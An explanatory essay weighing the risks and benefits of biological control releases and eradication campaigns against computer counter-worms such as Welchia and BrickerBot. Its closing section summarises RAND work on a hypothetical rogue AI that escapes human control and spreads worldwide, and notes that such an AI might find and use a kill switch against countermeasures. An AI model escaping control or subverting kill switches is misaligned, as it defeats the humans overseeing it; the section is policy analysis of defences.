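Biological control can cause large losses even if it rarely causes harm. The expected loss from a release is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability, so one very large loss can outweigh thousands of harmless releases.

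The wolfsnail, one of 2,677 species of invertebrate agent introduced worldwide by 2006, exterminated about thirty species in the Society Islands. Even if no other agent had ever caused an extinction, the average would be one extinction for every 89 agents, though only 0.04% of agents would have caused any. If the much less certain estimate of 134 extinctions worldwide is correct, the average rises to one for every 20 agents.

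Reducing the number of harmful agents may therefore do little to reduce the harm. Suppose that ten agents in a thousand cause extinctions, with nine of them eliminating one species each and the tenth eliminating thirty:

| Policy | Harmful agents | Species lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 39 |
| Block eight of the nine lesser agents | 2 | 31 |
| Block only the worst agent | 9 | 9 |

The share of agents that cause harm is a poor measure of safety, as these invented numbers illustrate. The second policy cuts that share by 80% but reduces losses by only 21%, while the third cuts the share by 10% and reduces losses by 77%.

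Small risks also add up over many releases. If each release independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred releases would be about 63%.

### The benefits, and the cost of doing nothing

A few successes also account for much of the benefit of biological control. The vedalia beetle saved California's citrus industry from a scale insect, and conservationists much later used it to protect native plants in the Galápagos Islands from the same insect. Messing and Wright credit the project against the cassava mealybug in Africa with saving millions of lives and billions of dollars.

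Some smaller programmes have also paid for themselves many times over. The National Academies describe an American programme that released 11 species of parasitic wasp against the alfalfa weevil. The programme returned an estimated $87 for every dollar spent, with no known harmful side effects. Suckling and Sforza put the benefits of the main American weed programmes of the twentieth century at more than $180 million a year after research costs, mostly from savings on herbicide.

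In South Africa, agents released against weeds also protect water supplies and native vegetation. In 1962 the country began releasing two seed-feeding insects against *Hakea sericea*, an invasive shrub that was displacing plants in the fynbos, a type of shrubland found only in South Africa. Another programme released leaf beetles against two invasive nightshades. The beetles had fed on eggplant and native nightshades in the laboratory but had never been pests of eggplant in the wild. One of them now heavily damages its target across the country, and Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack on eggplant, in a private vegetable patch.

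When the pest threatens wildlife, the benefits and risks are easier to compare because both involve native species. Van Driesche and colleagues (2010) reviewed 70 projects intended to protect nature. Of the 21 directed at insects, 17 helped protect biodiversity. For weeds, Suckling and Sforza cite a New Zealand study that measured benefits on the same five-step scale they used for harm. It found that 24% of agents in New Zealand had moderate to massive benefits, thirty times the 0.8% of agents worldwide that caused harm of that size. The two figures cover different sets of agents, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

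Leaving a pest alone can also cause extinctions. Worldcrunch cites a 2023 report finding that invasive species played an important part in 60% of known plant and animal extinctions. Some of those invaders were biological control agents. But most pests arrive without approval, and rejecting a control agent doesn't stop them.

The usual alternative to biological control is spraying pesticides. Messing and Wright cite estimates that pesticides cause 300,000 poisonings and at least 10,000 cases of cancer a year in the United States. Between 1945 and 1989, American farmers increased their use of insecticide tenfold, yet the share of crops lost to insects rose from 7% to 13%. Researchers who compared two treatments for the European corn borer judged that spraying the insecticide deltamethrin posed much higher risks to health and the environment than releasing a parasitic wasp.

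These comparisons favour biological control only if the agent works. If an agent becomes established but does not control the pest, farmers keep spraying as before, and any harm the agent does to other species adds to the harm from spraying. A fair assessment therefore has to multiply the benefits by the chance of success and the harm by the chance of disaster.

### What the worst cases have in common

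The risk of serious harm depends most on the kind of animal introduced. In the Latin American review, both of the introduced vertebrates caused serious harm, compared with one of the 452 introduced insects and other invertebrates. The wolfsnail and the flatworm, which did similar damage elsewhere, are also predators that eat many kinds of prey. Averaging these predators with wasps that attack a single genus overstates the risk from the wasps and greatly understates the risk from the predators.

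Ecologists call an effective specialist a "search-and-destroy" agent. Specialization makes it both effective and safer, because its numbers fall along with those of its target. A "lying-in-wait" agent is a generalist that lives on other food until the pest appears. Its varied diet makes it useful against new outbreaks but dangerous to native species.

Specialists become more dangerous when they multiply without controlling the target, as the two knapweed gall flies did and as the third seed fly on the 2018 list did on bitou bush in Australia. None of the three is known to have caused an extinction. The knapweed flies may have become more effective about thirty years after they established, once the weed's store of seeds in the soil ran down, which would reduce the flies' side effects.

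Weed agents attack other plants at nearly the same rate whether or not they become very common. Hinz and colleagues found attacks after 46 of 336 releases in which the agent became very common and 39 of 316 in which it stayed scarcer. Attacks depend more on whether close relatives of the weed grow nearby. All the moderate or worse damage that Suckling and Sforza found was to cacti and thistles, from agents released against other cacti and thistles. North America has many native thistles, and 87% of the harmful releases of weed agents there affected native plants, compared with 48% in Australia. But a lack of close relatives does not fully prevent attacks, since Hawaii and New Zealand also have distinctive native plants and their rates of attack were not unusually low.

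The worst extinctions also took place on islands where the prey had few defences and no refuge. A predator can reach every valley of a small island within a decade, whereas on a continent it would be one danger among many.

Lack of regulation explains less of the harm from biological control than its defenders often suggest. Messing and Wright complain that early releases, such as the mongoose that planters brought to Hawaii before the islands regulated such imports, have tarnished the record of later, better regulated ones. But by their own account Hawaii has had rules since 1890, and officials there still released the wolfsnail in 1955.

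## Removing an agent after it has spread

People have removed established control agents from some islands, but nobody has removed one that had spread across a continent. Even on an island, the work can take decades and may leave the original pest in place. After the agent is gone, a native species can recover unaided only if some of its members survived in the wild. Otherwise, its return depends on captive animals.

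### The mongoose on Amami-Oshima

In 1979 someone brought about thirty mongooses from Okinawa to Amami-Oshima, a hilly, forested island of 712 km², to kill habu vipers and rats. Neither pest declined much. By 2000 the mongooses occupied about half the island. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024) estimates that there were about 10,000 that year. This figure adds later births to an estimate of 6,000, so it is closer than it looks to the lower figure in *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information*.

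Municipalities began trapping in 1993 to protect crops and livestock, and in 2000 the government started paying a bounty for each mongoose. Bounty trappers caught many, but they worked mainly along roads because the mountain forest was difficult to trap in. Each mongoose uses only a small area, so those deeper in the forest never met a trap, and the occupied area did not shrink. A bounty also gives trappers little reason to pursue the last few animals, because their income falls as mongooses become scarce.

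In 2005 Japan's Ministry of the Environment set up a professional crew, the Amami Mongoose Busters. They introduced lethal pipe traps, which don't need daily visits as cage traps do, so the crew could cover almost the whole island with more than 30,000 traps. They also designed a longer pipe that caught fewer native spiny rats. According to the ministry, the crew logged over 2 million trap-days (one trap set for one day) every year from 2008 to 2020.

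From 2008 the crew also used dogs to track mongooses to their burrows. In 2016 a small group of mongooses turned up on a roadside slope covered with netting to hold back falling rocks, where neither traps nor dogs worked well. The crew put out bait containing diphacinone, a rat poison, in April 2017 and March 2018, and cameras there never photographed another mongoose. The crew trapped the last known mongoose on the island in April 2018.

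By then trappers had caught more than 32,000 mongooses. The last few took by far the most effort. Between April 2017 and March 2019, the crew caught only one in over 4 million trap-days. Bounty trappers worked 586 person-years and employed staff worked 820, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2024). The total is rough because bounty trappers chose their own hours, but it comes to about 47 person-years for each mongoose released in 1979.

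### How the ministry decided that none were left

Empty traps may mean that the mongooses are gone or that the survivors are avoiding the traps. The crew therefore kept searching for almost six more years, during which the dogs and their handlers walked 14,789 km. Researchers then used the records to calculate the probability of eradication with two models, one based on areas of the island and the other on mongoose numbers, and got 99.7% and 98.9%.

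A much simpler calculation illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some mongooses are left, and that a year's search would find them with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing for *n* years, the probability that they have gone is 1/(1 + (1 − *d*)ⁿ). These are the results for two invented values of *d*:

| Years without a mongoose | Search finds survivors 60% of the time | Search finds survivors 20% of the time |
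|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 56% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 79% |

Six years without finding a mongoose are convincing evidence of eradication only if the search was thorough. Mongooses had survived on the netted slope despite the traps, which showed that trapping alone could miss some. Using dogs and cameras as well reduced this risk, since an animal that avoids one method may not avoid the others. Any survivors would also have bred. The population grew by an average of 32% a year between 1979 and 2000, and at that rate the survivors would have multiplied about fivefold in six years.

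The ministry declared the mongoose eradicated on 3 September 2024. People had cleared mongooses from nine other islands, but the largest one with a long-established population was only about 1 km².

Native animals began to recover long before the last mongoose died. In one study area, the Amami rabbit and several other species had fallen to about a fifth of their earlier numbers by 2001–02. By 2013 researchers had reported increases in the rabbit, two native rats and three frogs, and the Amami thrush and Amami woodcock later spread. All these species had survived somewhere on the island, so they could return without captive breeding.

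The island still has feral cats, which the ministry now considers the most dangerous predators there. Mongooses could also return in cargo from Okinawa's main island, where there is no prospect of eradicating them, according to The Japan Times (2024), so the ministry still uses cameras and dogs to watch for them.

### Cane toads: training predators

The crew trapping mongooses on Amami-Oshima used about 42 traps per square kilometre. Covering the cane toad's Australian range at that density would take about 50 million traps. Toads also replace their losses much faster. A female mongoose on the island had about one litter a year, averaging 2.26 young, whereas a female cane toad can lay more than 10,000 eggs at once.

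Some researchers have therefore tried to protect predators from the toads. An animal that becomes sick after eating something often avoids it afterwards, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. The first toads to reach a new area are mostly large adults, so a predator's first toad is likely to kill it. Before these adults arrive, researchers try to feed predators toads small enough to make them sick without killing them.

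Georgia Ward-Fear and her colleagues offered small live toads to wild yellow-spotted monitors in the Kimberley just before the invasion front arrived. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained lizards.

To teach freshwater crocodiles to avoid toads, researchers removed the poison from toad carcasses, added a chemical that causes nausea, and put out 2,395 of these baits in four gorge systems. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* reports that the crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken. When live toads arrived, many crocodiles died at an untreated site but not at nearby treated ones. A single untreated site is weak evidence about survival, but the crocodiles' choice of bait supports the explanation that they had learned to avoid toads.

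Training predators does not reduce the number of toads. For the benefit to last, the trained animals have to breed and their young have to learn too. Learning becomes easier once toads breed locally, because young predators can then meet small toads before large ones.

### Tadpoles that eat toad eggs

Tingley and colleagues also describe exploiting the toads' cannibalism by baiting traps with the poison that leads tadpoles to toad eggs. The traps catch many toad tadpoles and very few native ones. But trapping 99% of the tadpoles from a clutch of 10,000 still leaves 100, and only two of these have to survive and breed to replace their parents. The remaining tadpoles also face less competition for food.

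Scientists at Macquarie University in Sydney have used gene editing to produce tadpoles that never turn into toads. They propose putting these "Peter Pan" tadpoles into ponds to eat the eggs of wild toads. Because the tadpoles cannot breed, people could end the programme by not restocking the ponds. The method would be much easier to reverse than a classical release, but laborious to use across a large part of a continent. Releasing the tadpoles into open ponds requires a licence from Australia's gene technology regulator.

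### A barrier without water

In Western Australia, the toads' need for water may provide a way to stop them. The Great Sandy Desert nearly reaches the coast between the Kimberley and the Pilbara to its south-west, leaving a narrow strip of cattle country. In the dry season, toads could cross this strip only by using water that people supply for livestock. Reid Tingley and colleagues estimated in 2013 that keeping toads out of about 100 water points could protect 268,000 km² of land beyond the strip.

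A cane toad barrier using modified water troughs has its final funding and approval, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026). It has not yet been tested against an advancing toad population. Rain creates temporary pools, so the waterless strip must be wider than the toads can cross in one wet season.

A barrier also can't stop toads carried past it in vehicles. One such hitchhiker turned up in Adelaide in November 2026, and The Queenslander reports relief at its removal. Catching one stray toad is feasible, but people will need to keep looking for others beyond the barrier.

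### Cats, a virus and mice on Marion Island

People released cats on Marion Island, a South African possession in the sub-Antarctic, and later released another agent to control the cats. *In 1949, five cats were put ashore on sub-Antarctic Marion Island* (2026) reports that the cats were supposed to control mice that sealers had left behind. The cats' descendants instead ate large numbers of burrow-nesting seabirds, and by 1977 there were about 3,400 cats.

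That year, researchers released feline panleukopenia virus, which causes an often fatal disease in cats, on Marion Island. By 1982 only about 600 cats were left, a fall of roughly 29% a year. The virus threatened far fewer species than the cats did, since it infects cats and some related carnivores, and Marion had no native land mammals.

The virus could not eradicate the cats on its own. Cats that recovered were immune, and as the population shrank, a sick cat met fewer others it could infect. An outbreak dies down when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Hunters then spent 14,725 hours shooting and trapping, and they trapped the last cat in 1991, which left the virus with no host on the island.

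Mice remained on Marion Island after the cats were removed, and they now attack seabirds, including albatross chicks and some adults. Removing the cats may have helped the mice, but it is probably not the only reason for the attacks. The island has become warmer, which favours mice, and they have eaten much of its invertebrate life. The cats had also failed to eliminate the mice in more than forty years.

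Conservationists plan to drop poisoned bait from the air across the whole island, because a few surviving mice could repopulate it. Misson (2026) puts the cost at $25 million in *Llevaron cinco gatos a una isla para controlar una plaga de ratones*. Cooper (2026) reports in *The Mouse-Free Marion Project continued to spread the word during 2026* that the mice were still on the island in late 2026, when the campaign was giving talks to raise awareness of the plan.

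Macquarie Island, an Australian island in the same climate zone, gives some idea of what Marion's birds might gain. Its cats were gone by 2000, and its rabbits and rodents by 2014. Hindustan Times' *In 2000, cats were eradicated from Macquarie Island* (2026) reports that blue petrels returned to the main island and increased by about 14% a year, a rate that doubles a population in just over five years. Surveys recorded about 5,588 breeding pairs by 2018, but the birds still nested in only a limited part of the island.

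### The wolfsnail declines without a campaign

People have to return tree snails to an island, unlike petrels, which can fly back from elsewhere. The snails will then survive only if predation is low enough. According to *The current status of Partula snails*, there is no realistic prospect of eliminating the rosy wolfsnail, so *Partula* will have to live alongside it wherever it remains.

The wolfsnail has apparently died out on several of the Society Islands, including Huahine, without any campaign to remove it. It survives on Tahiti and Moorea. Gerlach and colleagues report that a 2015 survey found live wolfsnails in 47% of 92 valleys on Tahiti and 31% of 26 valleys on Moorea. Large outbreaks still occurred in several Tahitian valleys from 2007, but most soon subsided.

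Nobody knows why the wolfsnail declined in the Society Islands. Christensen and colleagues attribute its near-extinction on Chichijima, in Japan, to the New Guinea flatworm. The flatworm is a less likely explanation on Raiatea, where wolfsnails were already rare by 2004 but the flatworm was not recorded until 2016. It could have gone unnoticed for years, but twelve years is a long time to miss it. The wolfsnails may have run out of food after eating most of the native snails.

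Few *Partula* tree snails were left to benefit. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 29 of the 51 species in the Society Islands are extinct and that another ten survived only in captivity in 2024. The flatworm is now the main predator of the snails that remain in the wild.

### Returning *Partula* to the wild

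The captive snails exist partly by luck, because geneticists had kept nine species for research since the 1960s. These became the basis of a conservation programme when the wild populations disappeared. Biologists collected more species between 1991 and 1995, as the wolfsnail spread. All captive *P. tohiveana*, a species from Moorea, descend from four snails alive in 1988.

After wolfsnails broke into the fenced reserve on Moorea, conservationists looked for places where *Partula* could survive without a fence. On Tahiti they had found wild *P. clara* on tall Tahitian chestnut trees, and they suspected that the bare, dry trunks discouraged wolfsnails from climbing. From 2015 they released captive-bred snails in pots fixed to trees, up to two metres above the ground. They marked the shells with paint, so any snail without paint had probably hatched in the wild.

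Most of the released snails disappeared within months, but on Moorea searchers found a newborn *P. tohiveana* in September 2016 and a wild-born adult two years later. In September 2024 they found four adults and 13 young without the paint used to mark released snails, enough for Gerlach and colleagues to consider the population re-established. *P. tohiveana* became the first invertebrate to return after being extinct in the wild, and its Red List status changed to critically endangered in 2025. Seventeen snails are still very few, and the researchers do not claim that the population will last.

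The success also doesn't support the idea behind the releases. All but one of the wild-born snails were less than a metre above the ground, where predators should reach them easily. They live in a tangle of climbing pandanus, and the researchers suggest that a predator following a trail there has too many routes to choose from. Snails may also live higher up, where searchers on the ground can't see them.

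Lower predation probably matters too. *P. tohiveana* has only about 16 young a year, while captive *P. clara* and *P. hyalina*, two of the species that survived on Tahiti, have 40 or more. The return of such a slow breeder suggests that Moorea's predators now kill far fewer snails than they did in the 1980s.

Since 2004, searchers have found scattered wild survivors of other *Partula* species in 35 valleys on Tahiti and 11 on Moorea, as Gerlach (2026) reports in *Extinction accounts*. One group on Moorea had returned to its pre-wolfsnail density by 2012, then dwindled without leaving dead shells. In 2026 a population turned up about 300 metres away, so the snails may have moved. Some released snails that seemed to disappear may also have moved.

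An analysis of the monitoring records found no significant link between *Partula* numbers and either predator. But many searches found no *Partula* at all, and the predator counts were incomplete, so the result is weak evidence that predators no longer matter.

The releases have grown. ZSL's *7,000 'glow-in-the-dark' snails return to island homes* (2025) reports that zoos sent nearly 7,000 snails to four islands in 2025, bringing the total to almost 40,000 in ten years. During those releases, the team found a wild-born *P. varia* on Huahine, the first in more than thirty years. Bassi's *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (2026) reports that another 500 snails were on their way from Detroit to Tahiti in September 2026.

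In 1991 biologists took 221 *P. varia* and 17 *P. arguta* snails from Huahine into captivity. *P. varia* bred there, but *P. arguta* is extinct and cannot be returned to the island, even though Huahine may now be free of wolfsnails.

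## Computer worms released to fight other worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Many worms enter through a software flaw, and each infected computer then searches for others with the same flaw. A counter-worm is a worm released to remove or block another one. It can reach computers whose owners never install updates, without anyone having to find those computers first. Self-spreading predators similarly appealed to governments because nobody had to collect the snails by hand.

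The idea of using one program to remove another that spreads across a network is almost as old as computer worms. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version of Creeper that copied itself, and a program called Reaper that removed Creeper. Both programs ran on a small research network, so they did not show what a counter-worm would do on millions of strangers' computers.

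### Blaster and Welchia

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and issued an update, or patch, to fix it. Many computers still lacked the patch on 11 August, when the Blaster worm appeared. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to the US Congress, reports that Blaster infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours. It could crash Windows, and many users had to restart their machines repeatedly.

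Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared a week later, on 18 August. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it was there, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer to finish the installation. It also searched for more computers to enter. According to the UC Davis notice *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, the worm would delete itself once the date reached 1 January 2004.

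The searching did most of the harm, because infected computers sent out so many messages that they clogged their own networks. The US Navy's intranet had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognized that worm, but it still lacked Microsoft's patch. Staff were testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems, a precaution that a Navy captain said usually helps but sometimes backfires. They were about to install it when Welchia got in and brought web services on 50,000 PCs to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003).

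In a 2003 mailing-list post, *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver called the case the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, but the network had about 97,000 users at the time, so 50,000 PCs would be closer to half.

Other organizations also had trouble:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped with Blaster, but its network could not handle Welchia's traffic, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003).
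- Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand at Vancouver airport. In Kentucky, Welchia interfered with the state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support (CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*).
- The State Department shut down connections to its embassies for nine hours on 23 September, which stopped background checks on visa applicants (Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003)).

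ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that the United States could not issue a visa anywhere in the world during those nine hours. A spokeswoman quoted in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* denied that Welchia had infected the visa database itself. The outage occurred because the department had quarantined the database's network to contain the worm.

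The restarts also caused trouble. An administrator can schedule a restart for a quiet hour, but Welchia restarted computers regardless of what they were running. UC Davis listed random restarts among the signs of infection.

### Which worm did more damage

No source gives a total for Welchia that can be compared directly with Blaster's. The risk firm mi2g put Blaster's economic damage at $525 million, a rough figure based on samples of lost productivity (Canadian Underwriter, *Economic damage from Sobig virus estimated at US$7.05 billion*). Symantec counted more than 572,000 Blaster infections within weeks (Internet News, *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*). ESJ reports that Welchia compromised hundreds of thousands of computers.

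Welchia was probably worse than Blaster for the networks it entered. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, judge that it disrupted them far more than Blaster, which searched for new computers slowly. According to OODA Loop, Symantec gave Welchia its second-highest threat rating because it severely disrupted company networks. Blaster also did serious harm, forcing Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration to close and affecting computers in Ontario's emergency response system just after a major blackout.

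The two worms also harmed different organizations. Most US federal agencies avoided serious disruption from Blaster, but some of them then lost their internet connections because of Welchia. The counter-worm was the greater problem for these agencies, although their unpatched computers had still been vulnerable to a worse attack.

Welchia contributed little to Blaster's initial decline. In one monitored part of the internet, Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for roughly four days. This happened before Welchia appeared, much as giant African snails declined in valleys that the wolfsnail had not reached. Blaster was still infecting computers a year later, after Welchia's expiry date. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but according to Microsoft it sometimes failed to install the patch.

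Welchia's author may not have meant to help. Weaver and Ellis write that the worm also opened a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer. They think its author had it install the patch to keep out competitors, and had it remove Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable.

### Racing a worm with a head start

Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions*, describe the contest with equations like those for predators and prey. Suppose that *S* computers are vulnerable but uninfected, *A* have the original worm and *C* have the counter-worm. The rates *b*ₐ and *b*꜀ measure how readily each worm spreads. If nobody repairs computers by hand, the number with the original worm changes at the rate

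d*A*/d*t* = *A*(*b*ₐ*S* − *b*꜀*C*).

The original worm therefore declines only when *b*꜀*C* is greater than *b*ₐ*S*. At the start, *S* is much larger than *C*. With 1,000 computers and one copy of each worm, the counter-worm would have to spread almost 1,000 times as fast as the original to prevent any growth. A realistic counter-worm can't spread that fast, so it can limit an outbreak but not prevent one.

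In simulations with 1,000 vulnerable computers, the original worm still infected up to 35% of them when both worms started together and searched at the same speed. When the counter-worm searched twice as fast, the figure was 2%. At equal speeds, the counter-worm had to start within half a second of the original to keep the figure below 50%. The simulated worms spread faster than real ones because every address they tried belonged to a vulnerable computer.

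Weaver and Ellis are more pessimistic because they assume that a counter-worm cannot enter a computer that the original has already infected. Attackers often fix the flaw they used, to keep rivals out. Under this assumption, two equally fast worms released together get half the computers each. Weaver and Ellis also simulated releasing the counter-worm after the original had infected 30 of 300,000 vulnerable computers, or 0.01%. In the median of 100 runs, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the computers. One copy competing with 30 equally fast ones should get about one computer in 31, which is close to the simulated result.

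A late counter-worm has to be faster because equal speed preserves the original's lead. Suppose that the original worm doubles every hour and that someone releases one copy of a counter-worm ten hours later, when the original has 1,024 copies. If the counter-worm also doubles every hour, it will stay 1,024 times rarer until the vulnerable computers run out. These are the results for faster counter-worms among 300,000 computers:

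| Counter-worm's speed | Hours after the original's release when it catches up | Computers with the original by then |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | Never | All or nearly all |
| Twice as fast | Never: it would need 20 hours, but the computers run out after about 18 | About 243,000 (81%) when the computers run out |
| Three times as fast | 15 | About 33,000 (11%) |
| Four times as fast | 13.3 | About 10,000 (3%) |

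These invented numbers do not account for any cleaning of infected computers. A counter-worm that could clean them might still end the outbreak, but the original worm would already have had time to steal data or do other damage. Faster searching also creates more traffic, which was how Welchia did its damage, and attackers can use any technique that makes a counter-worm faster.

### Hajime and BrickerBot

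Later programs competed for household devices such as cameras and internet routers, which often have weak passwords and rarely receive updates. In 2016 the Mirai worm turned many of these devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) cites research on how 39 variants of Mirai infected devices and kept control of them, so a counter-worm would have to compete with many versions of Mirai.

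Researchers discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016. It spread to the same kinds of device as Mirai and blocked some of the routes that Mirai used to get in. According to a news report reproduced in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), its only visible action was to regularly display a message from its author, which began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who tries to improve security. But Hajime also installed a backdoor, so its author could later have used the devices for an attack, and a researcher quoted in the report questioned whether the author could be trusted. The protection was also temporary, because restarting a device erased Hajime and left the original weakness in place.

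BrickerBot, which researchers reported in April 2017, erased the storage of insecure devices and cut their internet connections, leaving many of them useless. Its anonymous author presented this as a way to stop the devices from attacking other people, and claimed to have disabled more than ten million of them, though nobody has confirmed that number. A disabled camera can't join a botnet, but its owner may well replace it with an equally insecure one.

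### The case for counter-worms

Worms can spread faster than people can respond. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to Dacey. In *Worm vs. Worm*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) argued that existing defences were inadequate against such worms and proposed a method for turning a malicious worm into one that removes the original. They reported that the method was effective in simulations based on three real worms, but noted important limitations.

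Some owners will never act, however long they have. Blaster's survival for more than a year suggests that many people did not know their computers were infected or did not care. Leaving a computer infected also harms people other than its owner. This argument is strongest for abandoned household devices whose manufacturers no longer provide updates.

### Consent, testing and recall

Weaver and Ellis answer that anyone with permission to change a computer can install ordinary update software on it, while entering one without permission is a crime. In the United States it is a felony, whatever the intention. A government cannot solve the problem by authorizing a counter-worm, since the worm may spread to countries that have not agreed to it. The objection is convincing for company networks, but it leaves no remedy for devices that nobody maintains.

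A counter-worm could give owners a chance to update their devices before it does so itself. Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in rotten apples*, modelled one that enters a device, lies dormant and prompts the owner to install an update. If the owner does not respond in time, the worm becomes active, spreads to other devices and installs the update itself. It still enters the device without the owner's permission.

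The botnet can survive indefinitely if owners usually update before the counter-worm becomes active, because the counter-worm then hardly spreads. If owners respond slowly and the counter-worm waits for them, the botnet may cover almost every device at some point. The counter-worm eliminated the botnet when every device could reach every other, but in one less uniformly connected network, more than 20% of devices were still infected after the counter-worm had disappeared. Bonacina and colleagues conclude that a counter-worm cannot wait long for consent if it is to prevent a large botnet.

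Testing also takes too long when a counter-worm is written after an outbreak has begun. The Navy had spent about a month testing Microsoft's patch on computers it managed itself. Whoever wrote a counter-worm would have to predict how both the patch and the worm would behave on unfamiliar machines, some of them in critical use. Releasing a prepared counter-worm automatically would save time, but the best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day, and a system that responded to every alarm would release a counter-worm each time.

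Recalling a worm is even harder. Unlike a mongoose or a snail, a worm can be programmed to expire, but Welchia's expiry date was 136 days after its release, and it disrupted the State Department on day 36. The expiry date also depended on each computer's clock and gave nobody a way to stop the worm sooner when problems appeared. Meanwhile, other people released modified versions of Welchia, which the original author could not control.

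### Updates that do not copy themselves

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which administrators send updates to computers that already have software for receiving them. The updates reach only those computers, so they cannot escape into other networks. They can also travel faster than a worm because they do not search for their targets. But someone has to install the receiving software first, and an attacker who already controls a computer may disable it.

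Researchers can sometimes use a program's update channel to make a repair that its maker has not provided. In 2026 the security company Eye Security sent over 2 million updates to disable an insecure updater in Time4Popcorn, a version of the video-streaming program Popcorn Time. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026), the updater could install unverified code with elevated privileges, so an attacker might have used it to build a botnet. Unlike a worm, the repair did not copy itself, but it changed software on computers that Eye Security did not own.

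A centrally controlled update can still cause harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which companies had installed to protect their Windows computers. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that it can detect attacks, and an error there can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Many of them did essential work, and the failures disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

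The update did not copy itself, and CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to receive its updates. Its wide reach and privileged access were enough to do the damage. CrowdStrike's checking program had failed to catch the error, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 and could have halted the release.

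CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which nobody could have done with Welchia. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

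## What the record implies for defensive AI

Defensive AI means AI systems that find, block or repair damage from attackers, malicious software or other AI systems. Oliver Sourbut, who writes mainly about AI, uses the cane toad to warn against letting such systems copy themselves. In his account, Queensland introduced the toad to solve one problem and ended up with two.

Sourbut concludes that fighting replicators (things that copy themselves) with other replicators has usually failed, and that a release is very hard to undo. In a footnote, Sourbut gives the cactus moth *Cactoblastis* as a counterexample, since it suppressed Australia's prickly pear without eating many native plants.

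The record supports the word "usually" for insect pests, since most introductions against them failed. But the cactus moth is one of many successes, and programmes against weeds have done much better. Sourbut is also too generous to the toad's promoters, who apparently never checked whether it would eat Queensland's beetles.

Using one organism to control another may work against some pests, but Sourbut would not expect the same approach to work for non-biological systems "without very good reason". The failures call for the same caution, since a toad's inability to reach beetles doesn't prove anything about software. The comparison is useful only where a program shares the traits that made the toad dangerous.

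Sourbut's discussion of new ways to control toads suggests one such trait, a built-in limit on spread. A virus can jump to other species, whereas a gene drive, a gene that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, mostly stays within one species because species rarely interbreed. The nearest equivalent in computing is an update channel, which has a similar limit.

### Two proposals for releasing an AI

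In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, considers releasing AI with no such boundary. The paper's scenario is an AI that has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI.

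Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take quickly and alone. Two of them are setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics and shutting down the internet. The third is releasing AI tools, for which the paper describes two designs:

| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use up computing power so that the rogue AI has less | Find the rogue AI on each computer and remove it |
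| Abilities it needs | Enter new computers and modify itself fast enough to keep competing | Enter new computers and defeat an opponent that adapts |
| How people would stop it | Ideally, a built-in kill switch | Human control, or goals that match those of humans |
| Main doubt | The rogue AI may adapt faster and remove the vermin | An AI strong enough to win may be impossible to control |

Vermeer compares digital vermin to an invasive pest that people introduce on purpose. The idea came from a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and going feral.

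Entering new computers is the easiest requirement to meet, because a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would already have shown that AI can do it. The kill switch is optional in Vermeer's account, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin.

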